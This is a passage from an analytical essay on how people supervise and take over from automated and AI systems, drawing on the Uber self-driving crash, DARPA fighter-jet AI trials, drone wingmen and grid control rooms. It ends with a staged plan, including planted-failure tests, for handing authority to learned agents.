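| 6 | | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects the woman, but classifies her as a vehicle | |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and holds back from braking for one second, without an alert | |
| About 1 | | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | |
| 0.02 | | Starts to steer |

The car's software kept reclassifying the woman as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it couldn't detect that she was crossing the road. Uber had added a one-second delay to prevent violent braking for false alarms, and relied on the operator to deal with real emergencies.

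The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the woman and start to respond. That was probably enough, since people who are already driving respond to a sudden event in about a second. Someone who had to be called back from another task would have needed more notice. An alert sounded as soon as the car recognised the emergency would have given the operator only 1.2 seconds, less than half the average takeover time in the studies that Zhang and colleagues combined.

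The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down towards it for 34 percent of the time the car was moving, and looked down 23 times in the three minutes before the crash. Her longest glance lasted 26.5 seconds and passed without incident, about 23 minutes before the crash and on the same stretch of road. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, so an operator could easily conclude that it was safe to look away.

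The NTSB found no evidence that the operator was fatigued, and she had been driving for only about 45 minutes. The board calls her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, which means monitoring a system too little because it seldom fails. It also blames Uber, which had replaced two-person crews with single operators about five months earlier. Supervisors rarely reviewed the video recordings of operators, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed hers. The few checks they did make had caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule in less than a year.

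A short simulator session would probably have missed all of this. Few participants would watch television with a researcher in the room, and none would have already made 73 uneventful trips. To reproduce the problem, a researcher would need to bring people back for months, leave them alone and then introduce a failure without warning. It would be cheaper to study people who already do the job. Uber's cars recorded how operators behaved at work, and regularly reviewing a sample of those recordings could have revealed the problem before anyone died.

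The crash also supports Bainbridge's advice to use an automatic response where failures happen too fast for people to respond. The car, a Volvo, came with its own emergency braking, but Uber's system switched it off whenever the car drove itself, partly because the two sets of radar could interfere. When Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's path, its braking system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 miles per hour in the other three, although the simulation assumed perfect sensors.

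### Fighter pilots and uncrewed wingmen

Air Combat Evolution, a DARPA programme, set out to measure pilots' trust in AI during flight. Under the plan DARPA described in 2021, a pilot in the back seat of a small jet would work on a battle-management task while an AI appeared to fly the aircraft. A safety pilot in the front seat would move the controls, following the AI's commands. Sensors would record the back-seat pilot's bodily responses and how often that pilot looked up from the task to check on the aircraft.

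Checking is probably the better of these measures, because a hard turn raises the heart rate of even a pilot who trusts the AI completely. Like the Volvo test track, the plan also lets people experience real motion and apparent automation while someone else keeps the vehicle safe. But a pilot who knows that a colleague is in front may relax for that reason rather than out of trust in the AI, and the sensors can't separate the two causes.

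The programme also used the X-62A, a heavily modified F-16 that AI agents can fly. According to DARPA, it flew practice dogfights against a crewed F-16 in 2023. Safety pilots on board could switch the AI off but never had to during the dogfights. The flights are good evidence about the AI's flying but provide little about takeovers, because nobody had to make one. A test pilot whose only job is to watch the AI is also much better placed to take over than a pilot with other work to do.

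On a later flight, in May 2024, an AI flew the aircraft at more than 550 miles per hour in pursuit of a crewed jet, with the Air Force secretary in the front seat (Copp, 2024, *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*). Over eight flights in April 2026, an AI agent carried out 27 intercepts of another aircraft (Ryan, 2026, *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts*). Earlier tests had relied more on simulated targets, but here the agent used live data from an infrared sensor. Parallel tests evaluated rules meant to keep autonomous aircraft within limits that operators set.

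An uncrewed wingman has no safety pilot on board, so a pilot in another aircraft has to supervise it remotely. In October 2025, an F-22 pilot used a tablet to command an MQ-20 drone over Nevada, according to Defense One's *The pilot of an F-22 just controlled a drone wingman in flight* (2025). A year later, an F-22 pilot directed a YFQ-44A, one of the aircraft the US Air Force is developing to fly alongside its fighters. The pilot gave high-level instructions and the drone's software carried them out, including manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks (D'Urso, 2026, *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*). The drones had flown beside crewed fighters that summer, but the fighters had not controlled them.

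These flights demonstrated control, in that the drone received the pilot's instructions and acted on them. Measuring trust would require other data, such as how often the pilot checked on the drone and whether those checks became more frequent when it performed badly. Testing handover would require planting a fault in the drone while the pilot was busy flying the F-22, then recording how long the pilot took to notice and correct it. The October 2026 flight also involved only one drone, so it did not test how a pilot handles two calls at once.

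People who want to field these systems often talk about increasing trust. In *'It's not science fiction'*, Barrett (2026) reports on a panel at which Michael Hiatt, chief technology officer of the counter-drone company Epirus, described a path from people in the loop to people outside it. He considers trust crucial when there are only seconds to respond to a threat. The page also cites former Air Force secretary Frank Kendall, who thinks simulations and exercises will be key to increasing trust between operators and uncrewed aircraft. Exercises can do that, but the drones need to fail in some of them for the trust to be calibrated. If every exercise goes well, pilots will learn to trust the drones without learning when they fail.

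### Control rooms

Grid operators already use simulators every day. *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (Marot, Rozier and colleagues, 2020) reports that operators look for solutions mostly by hand and test them in a simulation before acting. Operators can take months to get to know a different grid, so students with an hour's practice are poor substitutes for them.

GridOptions seems to be the furthest that AI advice has got with real grid staff. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* describes it as the first AI-based decision-support tool in the control room of a transmission system operator, a company that runs a high-voltage grid. It presents several options with evidence for and against each, rather than one recommendation for the operator to accept or reject. This is meant to make operators use their own expertise, so that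 they neither follow the AI blindly nor ignore it. Putting a tool into a control room shows that it can fit into the work, but not that operators catch its mistakes. Because the operator never gives up control, GridOptions also can't provide data on takeovers.

In rail and air traffic, too, learned agents are further from live operation than the older software. Swiss Federal Railways uses a control system that monitors trains in real time and suggests alternative routes. Researchers have tried multi-agent reinforcement learning for rerouting trains, but in a simulated railway called Flatland. In air traffic management, some tools balance controllers' workload up to seven days before a flight. People have ample time to review advice given that early, so it is a safer place to start but a poor test of decisions under time pressure.

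The European project AI4REALNET brings together grid, rail and air-traffic organisations with universities. In its framework, an AI assistant anticipates problems and makes recommendations, while another function continuously monitors the AI for anomalies. The assistant could also show operators patterns in their own decisions to make them aware of their biases. The paper illustrates the framework by applying it to an existing framework, so it is still a proposal rather than a trial with staff. The assistant described by Marot and colleagues is also a proposal. Like Bainbridge, Marot and colleagues warn that operators could lose their skills, and they want people to keep solving some problems by hand.

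Control rooms could be good places to check a simulator, because the same staff can use both the simulator and the real system. Blackouts are too rare to compare, so a researcher could use routine events instead, recording how soon operators look at an ordinary alarm and how long they take to relieve a mild overload, first in the training simulator and then during normal shifts. If operators check alarms within 10 seconds in the simulator but within 40 seconds at work, the simulator's results for emergencies are probably too optimistic as well.

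### Moving from the simulator to work

An organisation that wants to put a learned agent to work can give it authority in stages, and decide before each stage what result would end it:

| Stage | What the agent does | Results that should stop the move |
|---|---|---|
| Silent running | Receives live data and records what it would do, hidden from the operator | It would have caused serious harm without calling anyone, or its calls would have come too late or too often |
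| Limited authority | Controls a small part of the task, with extra protection | Operators miss too many planted failures, or the slowest takeovers exceed the time budget |
| Normal work | Controls its full share of the task, while logging continues | Operators check less and catch fewer failures, or nobody reviews the log |

Silent running has to last long enough for rare failures to appear. If failures come at random, once every $m$ hours on average, the chance of seeing at least one in $t$ hours is

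$$1 - e^{-t/m}$$

For an agent that fails on average once in 200 hours, 600 hours of silent running gives a 95 percent chance of seeing a failure. A control room that operates around the clock reaches 600 hours in 25 days, but an airport with one intruder a month would need recorded or staged intrusions. The operator shouldn't see the agent's choices, because they might influence the operator's own decisions, which the researcher wants to compare with the agent's.

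During silent running, only the operator's choices take effect. When the agent chooses differently, the team would have to replay its choice in the simulator to estimate what would have happened, and that estimate would be only as good as the simulator. The team also can't measure over-reliance during silent running, because nobody is relying on the agent yet.

Uber limited its cars' authority when it resumed testing in December 2018, nine months after the crash. The cars drove a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at up to 25 miles per hour, compared with 45 in Tempe. Each car again carried two people, and Volvo's emergency braking stayed on. A new camera system sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. Drivers could spend at most four hours per shift at the wheel, with a break after two.

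For the airport, limited authority could mean one learned drone that intercepts a friendly test drone, while people steer the other four. The team could plant failures during ordinary shifts without telling the operator when. Suppose it decides that operators may miss 5 percent of failures, and plants 40. The number of misses that should stop the trial depends on which mistake is worse:

| Stop after | Chance of stopping operators who miss 5% | Chance of passing operators who miss 13% |
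|---|---|---|
| 3 misses | 32% | 9% |
| 5 misses | 5% | 39% |

Five misses would be enough statistical evidence that the true miss rate is above 5 percent, but requiring five would pass many groups of operators whose rate is far higher. Stopping after three seems wiser, because passing a group that should have failed could lead to a crash, whereas stopping unnecessarily delays the project by a few weeks.

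Once the agent does its full share of the work, the log should still record every handover and how often operators check on the agent. Operators may check less because they have learned which situations are safe, so a drop in checking is a reason to go back a stage only if they also start to miss planted failures or take longer to respond. Operators should also do the task by hand regularly, and each new version of the agent should start again with silent running.

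Someone also has to read the log. Uber kept records only of the violations it found, and couldn't document how often it had checked the recordings of its drivers. An organisation in that position can't know whether its operators are watching. It should take back the agent's authority until it can find out.
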